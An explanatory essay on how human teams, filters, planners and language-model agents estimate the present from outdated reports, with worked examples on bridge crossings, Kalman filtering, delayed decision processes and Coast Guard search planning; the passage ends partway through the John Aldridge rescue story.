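# Acting on outdated information when communication is lost, in human teams and multi-agent systems

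## What is outdated state information, and when does it matter?

People and machines that work together often act on reports about things they cannot see, such as whether a road is open, where a colleague is, or what a shared file contains. Outdated state information is a report that was true when made but may no longer be true when used. The problem has long existed in rescue work and aviation, and engineers have studied it in databases and computer networks for decades. It now also affects software agents built on language models.

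Suppose a rescue team is heading up a valley. At 14:00 a scout crosses a bridge and radios that it is passable. At 14:05 the team's radio fails. At 14:20 the team reaches the last turning before the bridge and must choose between the bridge and a long detour. Its only information about the bridge is the scout's report from 14:00.

The team's information can be missing, late, outdated or false. Suppose the river carries off part of the bridge at 14:10 and the scout sends a warning. If the warning never gets through, the report is missing. If a messenger brings it at 14:30, when the team is already on the approach, the report is late. The 14:00 message arrived promptly and was accurate when sent, but it became outdated when the bridge was damaged. If the scout had been standing on the wrong bridge, that message would have been false from the start, and a better radio would not have corrected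 it.

In all these cases, the team reaches the turning expecting a bridge that isn't there, but the remedies differ. Sending a warning twice helps when the first one might be lost, but not when the scout misread the map. Lost messages and unseen changes are also separate causes of this error. A dead radio does no harm while the bridge stands, and the team can be wrong about the bridge even when every radio works, if nobody saw it fall.

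### State, belief and age

The *state* is the set of facts about the world, including teammates, on which the right action depends. For the team at the turning, it includes the condition of the bridge and perhaps the scout's location, but not the colour of the railings. The team has only a *belief* about the state, which is a probability distribution over the possible present states, given everything the team has received. If only the bridge matters, the belief is a single number, the probability that the bridge is open. That belief should change with every minute that passes, even though the scout's message stays the same.

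A *delayed* message arrives late and a *lost* one never arrives. The definitions are simple, but a receiver cannot apply them at the time, because a message that has not come yet looks exactly like one that never will. Network engineers settle the matter by decree. The internet standard written by Almes, Kalidindi and colleagues (2016), *A One-Way Loss Metric for IP Performance Metrics (IPPM)*, counts a packet of data as lost if it fails to arrive within a chosen waiting time, and obliges anyone who publishes a loss figure to publish the waiting time with it. The standard also allows that for many uses the distinction is idle: a packet of sound that arrives after the moment for playing it "may as well have been lost". The same goes for a warning that reaches the team on the far side of the turning. (How long to wait, and what to conclude from silence meanwhile, is a harder question than the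 standard has to answer.)

The *age of information* is the time since the newest report an agent holds was generated. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, a survey of the field, write it as

Δ(t) = t − u(t),

where t is the present time and u(t) is the time at which the newest received report was generated. The clock starts when the scout looks at the bridge, whatever time the message arrives. If the scout looked at 14:00 and a relay station passed the message on at 14:04, then at 14:20 its age is twenty minutes, though the team has held it for only sixteen. While nothing new arrives, age grows by one minute a minute. When a newer report does arrive, age drops to that report's own age on delivery, which is zero only if delivery was instantaneous. Plotted over time, this gives a sawtooth whose teeth do not quite touch the floor.

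Subtracting one clock reading from another gives the correct elapsed time only if the clocks agree. If the scout's watch is five minutes fast, every report from the scout seems five minutes more recent than it is.

Nor is age the same thing as delay, and an attempt to keep information fresh by sending more of it can backfire. Yates and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which reports come up at random moments and pass one at a time, in order, through a channel that takes a random time to send each. If ρ is the fraction of time the channel is busy and the average sending time is one minute, the average age at the receiving end is

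1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ) minutes.

When the channel is busy a tenth of the time, the average age of the information is about 11 minutes, because reports are rare. When it is busy nine tenths of the time, the average is about 10 minutes, because each report waits behind older ones. The minimum is about 3.5 minutes, when the channel is busy about 53% of the time. Members of a radio net can therefore be nearly as badly informed when everyone reports constantly as when hardly anyone does. This result assumes that messages are sent in order. In this model, sending the newest report first removes much of the increase in age on a busy channel.

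### How a report loses value

How much a twenty-minute-old report is worth depends on the bridge. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that it changes between open and closed with probability 0.05 in any minute, whichever condition it is in. It might be a low causeway that a surging river covers and uncovers. Let qₙ be the probability that a report n minutes old is still right. It will be right a minute later if it is right now and nothing changes, or if it is wrong now and the bridge changes back:

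qₙ₊₁ = 0.95 qₙ + 0.05 (1 − qₙ) = 0.05 + 0.9 qₙ.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that the report's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a tenth each minute. An accurate report starts at q₀ = 1, so

qₙ = (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2.

The probability that the report is still right is 0.95 after one minute and 0.67 after ten. At 14:20 it is 0.56. Over time it approaches 0.5, the same probability the team would have without the scout's report.

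These probabilities somewhat overstate the value of an old report, since a coin toss already scores one half. A fresh report on a bridge equally likely to be in either state carries exactly one bit of information, while the ten-minute-old report carries about 0.09 bits. Yates and colleagues show more generally that the information the latest report carries about the present can never increase with age if the next state depends only on the present one (a *Markov chain*), the long-run pattern of change is steady, and the reporting times are unrelated to what the source is doing. A scout who calls in only when something has changed breaks the last condition.

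The same formula includes the source's accuracy. If the scout judges bridges correctly nine times in ten, the probability that the report is correct starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.64 after ten minutes. A fresh report reverses the loss due to age, but it cannot raise the probability above 0.9.

The rate of change matters more than the age. The table applies the same formula to things that change at other speeds.

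| Age of the report | Changes with probability 0.001 a minute | 0.05 a minute | 0.3 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.700 |
| 5 minutes | 0.995 | 0.795 | 0.505 |
| 10 minutes | 0.990 | 0.674 | 0.500 |
| 30 minutes | 0.971 | 0.521 | 0.500 |
| 60 minutes | 0.943 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

How long a report stays useful depends on how quickly the thing it describes changes. An hour-old report about a mountain road that opens or closes about every seventeen hours is nearly as good as a new one, but a five-minute-old report about a level crossing that changes every three minutes is useless. A team that discards everything older than ten minutes would therefore lose the road report and keep the crossing report.

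The chances of closing and reopening are less equal for real bridges than for this one, because a river can close a bridge faster than a crew can repair it. *On the Role of Age and Semantics of Information in Remote Estimation* (Luo and Pappas, 2025) gives the general form. It puts the probabilities of moving between states in a transition matrix and raises the matrix to the power of the report's age, measured in time steps. The row for the last reported state then gives the receiver's belief about the current state. As the report ages, that row approaches the long-run frequencies of the states, regardless of what was reported. Suppose an open bridge closes with probability 0.05 a minute and a closed one reopens with probability 0.01. The probability that a report of "open" is still right drops to 0.62 after ten minutes, falls below one half in the fifteenth, and eventually approaches about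 0.17. From the fifteenth minute on, "closed" is the better guess, even without a new report.

Luo and Pappas point out that the receiver in their model has to store only the latest report and the time it was made, not the history of messages. The calculation cannot start without that time.

How wrong a stale belief can become also depends on what it is about. A bridge with only two possible states limits the error, since the team can be wrong about it in only one way. Estimates of position or speed have no such limit. For a standard class of linear systems subject to random disturbance, Yates and colleagues report that the estimation error levels off as the information ages if the system is stable, and grows exponentially if it is unstable. A stable system can therefore go unobserved for much longer than an unstable one.

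How long a report stays usable also depends on what the team stands to lose. If the team will cross only when the bridge is at least 90 per cent likely to be open, it can rely on a report on the causeway for two minutes. If it will accept 75 per cent, because the detour is long and a casualty is waiting, it can rely on the same report for six minutes. So no single age makes a report outdated for every purpose. The team can also send someone ahead to look, but whether that is worth the time is a separate calculation.

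### Old is not the same as wrong

The age of information is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the information is still correct. *Exploiting Data Significance in Remote Estimation of Discrete-State Markov Sources* (2024) points out that a receiver with very old information may still be right, while one with recent information may be wrong. Engineers have therefore added a second measure, the *age of incorrect information*, which *Information Latency* (2026) describes as the length of time a receiver's belief has been wrong. *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* (2026) presents it as a way of combining freshness with correctness.

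In the bridge story, the river brings down the bridge at 14:10. At 14:09 the scout's report is nine minutes old and the age of incorrect information is zero. At 14:20 the report is twenty minutes old and the age of incorrect information is ten minutes. The second measure is the one that bears on whether the team gets hurt, but the team cannot calculate it without already knowing that the bridge is down. An investigator can calculate it afterwards, and a designer can do so in a simulation. The people on the road have only some idea of how fast bridges change and, if the report came with a reliable time, the report's age.

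### Not knowing that the picture is old

Not knowing the present state is a different error from not knowing that one's information about it is old. If two teams receive the same twenty-minute-old report that a causeway is open, and neither can see the causeway, they may still act differently. A team that knows the report's age puts the chance that the causeway is still open at 0.56 and treats the crossing as a gamble. A team that thinks the report is one minute old puts the chance at 0.95 and goes ahead. Only the second team is overconfident, and nothing in its situation prompts it to check again.

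Pilots have encountered this second error. Many light aircraft display weather radar images that a ground service assembles from many radar stations and transmits with an indication of their age. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2012), which investigates air accidents in the United States, warned in a safety alert that this indication can mislead. In extreme cases, which the NTSB does not consider typical, the oldest radar data in the image can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age on the screen. This can happen even when no data is lost in transmission, because the displayed age is not the age of the radar observations.

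A discrepancy of only a few minutes between the displayed and actual age of information can matter. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes an accident cited in the NTSB's alert, in which a light aircraft broke up in a developing rain shower and all five people aboard died. According to the NTSB, the last three images the pilot received would probably have shown an age of one minute, but the conditions in them were six, seven and almost eight minutes old. A growing shower can change considerably in seven minutes, and a pilot flying around it has reason to trust a picture marked as one minute old and to distrust one marked as eight. The accident does not prove that a correct label would have saved the flight.

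### Language-model agents

The same two errors arise with language-model agents, a newer kind of team member. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) reads observations, reasons and acts on something outside itself. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model chooses each action from its *context*, the text available to it at that moment, which consists of instructions, earlier messages and the results of earlier actions. To act or observe, it issues a *tool call*, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out, such as opening a file or clicking a button. The result is added to the context as text. Because the context has limited room, many agents also keep a *stored memory*, notes that the software saves elsewhere and brings back later, perhaps in another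 session.

The text in an agent's context is a record of the past. When an agent opens a file, the contents enter its context and stay the same even if a colleague or another agent edits the file a minute later. Nobody tells the agent about the edit, so its copy is out of date even though no message was lost. The world can also change while the model is thinking. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, call this the stale state problem and trace it to training in environments that don't change until the agent acts. For agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. That is long enough for a dialog box to open over the button the agent is about to click. With stored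 memory, the gap grows to weeks or months. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The assistant has received both remarks, but the second doesn't explicitly contradict the first, so it has to infer that the note about cycling no longer holds and plan the week's commute accordingly.

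## How should an agent estimate the present from an old report?

The simplest method, *holding the last value*, is to assume that nothing has changed. For example, someone who saw a car at a crossroads might assume it is still there five seconds later. The usual alternative is *dead reckoning*, which estimates the present position from the last known position, speed, heading and elapsed time. Sailors used the term by 1613, and inertial navigation systems still use the method.

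Suppose the car was travelling at 10 metres a second when last seen, five seconds ago. The agent can hold the old position as its estimate, or use dead reckoning, which assumes the car kept its speed and direction. If the car drove straight on, it is now 50 m away, so holding is off by 50 m and dead reckoning is exactly right. If it turned through a right angle at once, it is 50 m down the side street. Holding is still off by 50 m, but dead reckoning is off by about 71 m, the diagonal of a square with 50 m sides. If the driver braked hard at the crossroads, the old position is nearly right. At constant speed, dead reckoning is closer only if the car turned by less than 60 degrees.

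So the choice depends on what cars usually do at that junction. If half of them go straight on and half turn right, the guess with the smallest average squared error is midway between the two possible positions, about 35 m from each. That point is inside the building on the corner, so no car is ever there. Someone about to step into the road needs to know about both possible positions, which is why it is often better to keep a probability for each one than a single best guess.

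### Predicting and correcting

Dead reckoning gives a position but no measure of how accurate it is. The *Kalman filter*, which engineers have used since the 1960s, tracks both an estimate and its *error variance*, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It alternates between two steps. In the *predict* step, it moves the estimate forward using a model of how the tracked quantity changes, and raises the variance to allow for whatever the model leaves out. In the *update* step, it compares a new measurement with the prediction and moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. It moves the estimate further when the prediction is more uncertain or the instrument is more accurate.

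For one variable, suppose that the true value x is multiplied by a number a at each time step and then receives a random push with variance Q. An instrument measures x with an error of variance R. If x̂ is the current estimate and P its error variance, the predict step is

x̂' = a x̂,  P' = a²P + Q,

and the update step, given a measurement y, is

K = P'/(P' + R),  x̂ = x̂' + K(y − x̂'),  P = (1 − K)P'.

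K is the fraction of the way the estimate moves towards the measurement. The variance contains a² because variance is in squared units.

When a measurement is missing, the Kalman filter skips the update and keeps its prediction, which amounts to dead reckoning that also tracks the growing uncertainty. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) showed that, for linear systems with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, this gives the smallest average squared error possible from the measurements that arrived. Running the filter requires knowing which measurements arrived, but not how reliable the channel is.

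How the variance changes during a long gap depends on a. If a is between −1 and 1, old errors shrink and the variance levels off at Q/(1 − a²). If a is 1, as in a random walk, the variance rises by Q every step. If a is larger than 1, the system amplifies its own deviations, as a broom balanced on a palm does, and the variance grows exponentially.

Sinopoli and colleagues use an example in which a has size 1.25, Q is 1 and R is 2.5. When every measurement arrives, the variance after each update settles at about 1.4, a typical error of 1.2. Five steps after the last measurement, the variance is 28 and the typical error is 5.3. After ten steps, the variance is 274 and the typical error is 16.6. If the measurement at step ten arrives, K is 0.99, so the filter gives its prediction almost no weight, and that single measurement reduces the variance to 2.5.

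### How many measurements can go missing?

Since one report does so much, it might seem that an occasional report would always be enough. For an unstable system it isn't. Sinopoli and colleagues let each measurement arrive with a fixed probability λ, independently of the others, and asked when the expected error variance stays bounded over time. In the one-variable case with |a| above 1, it does so only if

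λ > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.25 the threshold is 0.36. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) gives a proof that shows where it comes from. The probability that j measurements have been missed since the last arrival is λ(1 − λ)ʲ, and after j misses the variance has grown roughly in proportion to a²ʲ. Long gaps are rare but produce very large errors. The average variance is the sum, over all j, of the probability times the variance, and it is finite only if a²(1 − λ) is less than 1.

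Censi also showed that the threshold is lower for the average absolute error than for the average squared error. The average absolute error stays bounded if the arrival probability exceeds 1 − 1/|a|.

| Growth per step, a | Arrival probability needed to bound the average squared error | Needed to bound the average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
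| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Between the two thresholds, the filter's estimate is usually adequate but very occasionally useless. With a = 1.25 and 30 per cent of measurements arriving, the expected variance grows without limit. Yet in the long run, 83 per cent of the time, fewer than five measurements have been lost since the last arrival, and the variance is then below 24. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, therefore consider the probability that the variance stays below a chosen bound. This measure seems better for a team that can tolerate an occasional poor estimate, while the average squared error suits cases where a single very large error would be disastrous.

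Some filters save computation by fixing K in advance at the value that suits a full supply of measurements, but they need more data. In the same example, the threshold for such a filter is about 0.45 instead of 0.36, according to Sinopoli and colleagues' formula, because after a gap the fixed filter still gives too much weight to its stale prediction.

These figures rest on the strong assumptions that the system is linear with Gaussian noise, that the filter has the right values of a, Q and R, and that losses are independent. The formula is exact for one variable and for some larger systems. For the general case, the 2004 paper gives only an upper and a lower bound on the threshold. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) later computed the threshold under fairly mild conditions.

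The assumption most likely to fail in the field is that losses are independent. Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledge that losses in a real sensor network tend to be correlated and can depend on what is being tracked, as when a fugitive nears the edge of the network. Similarly, a storm can knock out a radio and flood a bridge at the same time.

### Planning when every observation is late

An agent that acts changes the state it is trying to estimate, so its estimate needs to include those changes. Suppose an operator on Earth steers a rover on Mars. Her latest picture shows a rock straight ahead, but since that picture was taken she has sent two commands to turn left. If she plans from the picture alone, she will order a third turn.

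The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, and each step brings a reward. With a delay of k steps, the agent sees the state as it was k steps ago. It can still plan using that state and the k actions it has taken since. From these and the transition probabilities, it can calculate how likely each possible present state is, and then the expected reward of each next action. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the agent doesn't need any earlier history, because the last observed state already includes everything relevant from it. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, proved that a delayed problem reduces in this way to an ordinary one that differs only in the size of its state space.

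Planning is difficult because the number of cases grows exponentially with the delay. A rover on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has 100 states to plan for. With a delay of five steps, each square combines with 4⁵ possible sequences of moves, which makes 102,400 cases. With a delay of ten, there are about 105 million. *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007) proved that some problems have no smaller equivalent and that planning under delay is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. In the paper's experiments, planning over the full set of cases became impractical beyond a delay of five steps.

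Many of those cases are duplicates, though. On a grid where moves never fail, "north, then east" and "east, then north" lead to the same square, so the operator has no reason to plan for them separately. In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) merge all histories that produce the same belief about the present. When each action has only one possible outcome, the merged set is never larger than the original set of states, however long the delay. When outcomes are random, two histories rarely produce exactly the same belief, so Lee and colleagues merge those that nearly do and bound how much the approximation can hurt performance.

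Walsh and colleagues also describe cheaper strategies. The agent can stop and wait until its picture catches up, if its surroundings allow it to stand still. It can treat the old state as current, which is holding the last value again, and which works tolerably when little changes during the delay. Or it can do what they recommend for fairly predictable settings and simulate its recent actions forward, assuming the most likely outcome each time. If something other than the most likely outcome happens with probability at most δ, the resulting error in the computed value of a plan is at most

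γδR/(1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward available in one step and γ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Take γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, so that no plan can be worth more than 10. If surprises occur one time in a hundred, the error is at most 0.9. If they occur one time in ten the bound is 9, which is practically no guarantee.

Real delays also vary, so reports can arrive out of order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), an agent receives the state from step 3 before the state from step 2 and must hold the newer report until the older one arrives. This rule keeps the bookkeeping simple, but by the argument above, an agent that has the state from step 3 doesn't need the state from step 2 to estimate the present. An agent that can read the times on its reports does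 better to use the newest. When several linked subsystems report with different delays, one report is no longer enough, but Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith proved in *Networked Markov Decision Processes With Delays* that a central controller still needs only a limited history of measurements and actions.

### Why age is a poor measure of error

All these methods use the age of a report, but only together with a model of how the world changes. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that a system designed only to minimise age uses resources to confirm what the receiver already has right. Simply counting errors has a different fault, because it ignores how long an error has lasted. If a monitor shows a normal temperature while a machine is overheating, the hundredth minute of error adds the same penalty as the first, although the damage gets worse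 with time.

The age of incorrect information, which they introduced to avoid both faults, is in its simplest form

(t − V) × [1 if the estimate is wrong, 0 if it is right],

where t is the present time and V is the last time at which the estimate was right. Other versions ignore small errors, or start counting only after a grace period, which suits a machine that can tolerate a brief mistake.

A receiver that can't tell whether its stored value is correct can still maintain a probability that it is, as the monitor does in *Minimizing the Age of Incorrect Information for Real-time Tracking* (2021), and calculate the expected age of incorrect information. For example, suppose two reports of "open" are both twenty minutes old and were accurate when made. One concerns the causeway, which changes with probability 0.05 a minute, and the other concerns a mountain road, which changes with probability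 0.001 a minute. If the receiver keeps believing both reports, the expected age of incorrect information is about 4.3 minutes for the causeway and about 12 seconds for the road.

Maatouk and colleagues found that when transmissions are unlimited, sending an update at every opportunity minimises the average age, the error rate and the age of incorrect information. The best policy depends on the measure only when transmissions are limited, and it is then better to save them for moments when the receiver is wrong. The sender in their model can identify those moments because it gets instant, reliable acknowledgements and so always knows the receiver's current estimate. Two people on a failing radio link don't have such acknowledgements.

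### Cross, check or stay put

An estimate is only useful if it helps someone choose. Return to the rescue team and its causeway, and suppose that crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is open and −30 if it is closed. Doing nothing is worth 0. If q is the probability that the bridge is open, crossing is worth on average

10q − 30(1 − q) = 40q − 30,

which is positive only if q is above 0.75. By the decay formula for the causeway, an accurate report of "open" meets that standard for six minutes.

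Now suppose the team can check the bridge first. The check is immediate and always right, but it lowers the team's payoff by 2. The team will then cross if the bridge is open and stay if it is closed, so checking has an expected payoff of 10q − 2. This is better than crossing unchecked when q is below 28/30, or about 0.93, and better than doing nothing when q is above 0.2.

| Age of the "open" report | Probability open | Cross unchecked | Check first | Best choice |
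|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1.00 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Cross |
| 1 minute | 0.95 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Cross |
| 2 minutes | 0.91 | 6.2 | 7.1 | Check |
| 6 minutes | 0.77 | 0.6 | 5.7 | Check |
| 7 minutes | 0.74 | −0.4 | 5.4 | Check |
| 20 minutes | 0.56 | −7.6 | 3.6 | Check |

An agent that can check the causeway should rely on the report alone for only one minute, instead of six. Between two and six minutes, crossing without checking is still better than going home, but checking first is better still. Going home without checking is never the best choice, because the probability that the causeway is open never falls below one half. It does eventually become the best choice for a bridge that closes with probability 0.05 a minute and reopens with probability only 0.01. From the 53rd minute, the probability that this bridge is open is below 0.2, which is too low for checking to be worthwhile.

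The *value of information* is decision analysts' term for the benefit of learning something before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts usually measure it as an expected gain in money, and that for people who dislike risk there are rival definitions, such as the most a person should pay to find out. For the team, it is the value of deciding after a free check minus the value of the best decision without one. At q = 0.95 it is 1.5, less than the check's price of 2. Information is worth most when the decision is close, which need not be when the team is least certain about the bridge. Its value peaks at 7.5 when q is 0.75, where crossing and staying are equally good, and is 5.6 at q = 0.56, where the team is less certain about the bridge.

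The result of a check can also be out of date by the time it arrives. If a scout takes seven minutes to walk back from the causeway and reports that the bridge was open, the probability that it is still open is 0.74. That is too low to justify crossing, so the team would stay whatever the scout said, and the check would be useless. A scout who signals with a lamp avoids this delay.

The team makes this choice once, but a doctor monitoring a patient makes it repeatedly. Reisinger and Tam (2022) model the repeated choice in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*. Their decision-maker tracks the last observed state, the time since that observation and the current action. At each step, it compares the value of continuing that action without looking with the value of looking, at some cost, and then choosing again. It can't change its action without looking. This restriction fits a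 treatment that a doctor adjusts only after a test, but not the rescue team, which can turn back at any time.

### When the model of change is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that the agent needs to know how the world changes, and often it doesn't. Holding the last value doesn't require an estimate of the rate of change. A model with the wrong rate produces a precise probability that may be badly wrong, and the agent then acts on it with confidence.

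Suppose the team uses a dry-season estimate that the causeway changes with probability 0.005 a minute, but the true probability is 0.05. After ten minutes, the team believes the causeway is open with probability 0.95 and crosses without checking, expecting to gain about 8. The true probability that it is open is 0.67, so crossing loses 3 on average, and nothing reveals the mistake while the radio is dead.

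The Kalman filter has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. Its variance depends on a, Q, R and which measurements arrived, but not on their values. If Q is set far too low, the filter will therefore report a small variance however wrong its predictions are. K will also be too small, so the filter will correct its estimate too slowly even after contact returns. If the model is right, the differences between measurements and predictions have variance P' + R, so a run of differences much larger than this variance implies is a sign that something in the model is wrong.

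One response is to assume more change than seems likely. In the filter, this means raising Q, and on the causeway, it means using a flood-season rate whenever the season is in doubt. Old reports then lose their value sooner, and the team pays for checks it may not have needed. This is often worthwhile when the loss is 30 and the fee is 2, but it may not be when both mistakes are about equally harmful.

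The agent can also keep several models at once. If the team gives equal weight to the dry-season and flood rates, its ten-minute-old report has a 0.81 probability of still being right, so the team checks before crossing. New reports then shift the weights. If the check finds the causeway closed, the weight on the flood rate rises from 0.5 to 0.87, because that result is about seven times as likely under the flood rate. The team will then be more cautious with its next old report. Reisinger and Tam similarly extend their calculation to unknown parameters. When the rate is unknown, checking the bridge can be worth more than its effect on today's crossing, because the team also learns how fast the bridge changes.

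This works only if one of the models is roughly right. Suppose a team has allowed for a dry river and a flooded one, but not for a road crew that closes the causeway at four o'clock every afternoon. Averaging the two river models will not account for the closure, and the team will learn of it only by looking at the bridge or hearing from someone who has.

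## How do rescuers search from a last known position?

When a person, boat or aircraft goes missing, rescuers usually start from the *last known position*, the latest place and time at which someone reliably located it. They estimate where it could be by now, and revise that estimate when they search somewhere and find nothing. They lay out the search around a *datum*, a reference point, line or area. For an object adrift at sea, the datum moves with the estimated drift.

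Search theory grew out of the hunt for German submarines in the Second World War, according to *Advances in Search and Rescue at Sea* (Breivik, Allen and colleagues, 2012). The US Coast Guard used it to develop manual search methods in the 1950s, and in 1974 began using a computer program that estimated how likely a missing object was to be in each place. Since January 2007 it has used a successor, the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS), which Kratzke, Stone and Frost (2010) describe in a paper of the same name.

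### From a position to a probability map

In Scientific American's *How Are People Lost at Sea Found?*, a Coast Guard expert explains that search planners first ask whoever reported the boat missing when it left port, where the crew meant to fish, where else they might have gone and what survival gear they had. The answers often conflict, so planners sort them into *scenarios*, each a consistent story of what may have happened, and give the scenarios weights that add up to 1.

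The simplest scenario is a last known position and time, each with a margin of error. If the boat was on a voyage, the program must also estimate when trouble began. By default, it treats every moment of the trip as equally likely. A planner who knows of a dangerous stretch can mark it as a hazard and give each hour there up to ten times the normal weight. If a ten-hour trip includes one hour in such a stretch, the maximum weight raises the probability that the accident happened in that hour from 0.1 to 10/19, or about 0.53.

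The program then simulates up to 10,000 *particles* for each scenario. A particle is one possible history of the missing object, with its own starting point, starting time and path. It also has an object type, such as a life raft or a swimmer, because searchers may not know which they are looking for and the two drift differently.

A current carries a floating object along at the current's own speed. *Leeway* is the additional motion that wind and waves give the object relative to the water around it. It is slower than the wind and seldom points exactly downwind. For the Air France search described below, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, used measured leeway for a human body. In a wind of W metres a second, the body moves on average at

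1.17W + 10.2 centimetres a second downwind, and
0.04W + 3.9 centimetres a second to one side.

In a wind of 10 metres a second, this comes to about 19 km downwind and up to 4 km sideways in a day, in addition to the movement of the current. Nobody can predict which side, so the simulation switches sides at random times.

Forecasts of currents are also wrong, so the simulation adds a random error to the current for each particle, typically 0.22 knots along each axis. The effect depends on how long the errors last. If each hour's error were unrelated to the previous one, a particle would typically end the day about 1.1 nautical miles off course along each axis (a nautical mile is 1.85 km). If the same error lasted all day, it would be 5.3 nautical miles off. Stone and colleagues let the correlation between errors halve every hour, which gives about 1.8 nautical miles. Rescuers can also measure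 the current directly by dropping satellite-tracked buoys near the last known position. The Coast Guard has done this in most cases since 2002.

To draw the map, the program divides the sea into cells and adds up the weights of the particles in each. Breivik and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in such predictions has stayed "stubbornly high" despite better computers and ocean models. Errors in the currents, the winds, the last known position and the object's drift properties all accumulate. In their view, rescuers planning a search still often rely on hunches as much as on software.

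### Where to look first

A search succeeds only if the object is in the chosen area and the searchers detect it there. The chance of success is therefore the probability that the area contains the object, multiplied by the probability of detection if it does. The chance of detection rises with effort, but each extra hour adds less than the one before. To place its first search areas, SAROPS uses the formula

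probability of detection = 1 − e^(−c),

where c is the area that the searchers can sweep divided by the size of the area they have to cover. By this formula, enough effort to sweep the whole area once gives a probability of 0.63.

Suppose a boat is in a northern area with probability 0.6 or in a southern area of the same size with probability 0.4. A helicopter has ten hours, enough to sweep one area once. If it spends all ten hours in the north, it finds the boat with probability 0.38. If it spends five hours in each, the probability is 0.39. The best division is about seven hours in the north and three in the south, which gives 0.41.

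The helicopter should first search the north for about four hours. By then, the chance that the boat is in the north and the crew has missed it has dropped to 0.4, the same as the chance that it is in the south. An hour of searching is then equally useful in either area, so the crew should divide the remaining six hours equally between them.

Real search plans have more constraints. SAROPS assigns each aircraft a rectangle to search in evenly spaced parallel tracks, and the rectangles may not overlap. The program tries many arrangements, adjusts each until no small change improves it, and reports the best one. Kratzke and colleagues describe the result as a local maximum, so a better plan may exist.

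### What a failed search shows

After an unsuccessful search, the planners update the map. If wᵢ is the probability that the object is at location i, and pᵢ is the probability that the search would have found it there, the new probability is

wᵢ' = wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

After an unsuccessful search, rescuers multiply each location's weight by the chance that the search would have missed the object there. They then *renormalise* the weights, dividing each by the total so that they add up to 1 again.

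In the earlier example of the northern and southern areas, suppose a search of the north had a 0.9 probability of finding the boat if it was there. When that search fails, the north's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.06, and the south's stays at 0.4. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.46, gives a probability of 0.13 for the north and 0.87 for the south.

The rule also changes the estimate of what the searchers are looking for. Aircraft crews spot rafts more easily than swimmers, so a failed search from the air counts more heavily against a raft in that area than against a swimmer. If the object is moving, the program applies the rule to whole paths. A swimmer may drift into an area after the helicopter has left, so the program compares the positions of each particle and the helicopter at the same moment.

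The answer depends on the detection probability, which is often a guess. Suppose the crew was listening for the boat's distress beacon, and there was a 0.3 chance that the beacon was dead. The search would have found a boat in the north with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. After the search fails, the probability that the boat is in the north is 0.36 instead of 0.13. The silence also raises the probability that the beacon is dead from 0.30 to 0.48.

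Now suppose the crew listens over the north again and still hears nothing. A beacon that was dead on the first pass is still dead on the second, so the north's probability falls only to 0.32. If the planners mistakenly treat the second pass as independent, with the same 0.63 chance of detection, they will lower it to 0.17. A visual search would be more informative than a third listening pass, because a boat with a dead beacon is still visible.

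Renormalising can also hide a mistake. If the crew searches both areas with a 0.9 chance of detection and finds nothing, both weights fall by a factor of ten, and renormalising returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. The only warning is the total before renormalising, 0.1, which is the probability that the search would find nothing if the planners' assumptions were right. When this total is very small, the planners should suspect their assumptions. The boat may have gone somewhere that isn't on the map, but the rule can't reveal this unless the planners have kept some weight for "elsewhere", since zero multiplied by anything remains zero.

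### The rescue of John Aldridge

In July 2013 the Coast Guard used SAROPS to search for John Aldridge, a lobster fisherman whose last known position was of little use. He was alone on the deck of the *Anna Mary*, heading south from Long Island, when he fell overboard at about 3:30 in the morning. His partner, Anthony Sosinski, had last seen him at nine the previous evening and didn't wake until after six. *A speck in the sea* (The Bulletin, 2014), a reprint of Paul Tough's New York Times Magazine account, reconstructs the search hour by hour.

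Since Aldridge could have fallen in at any time during the night, the possible search area covered about 1,800 square miles. He could survive for at most 19 hours, according to a survival calculation. Aldridge was supposed to wake Sosinski at 11:30 p.m. and had not, so the Coast Guard narrowed the area by assuming he had probably fallen in before then, between 5 and 20 miles from the coast. But he had decided to let his friend sleep, and the first crews carefully searched water almost 30 miles north of him.

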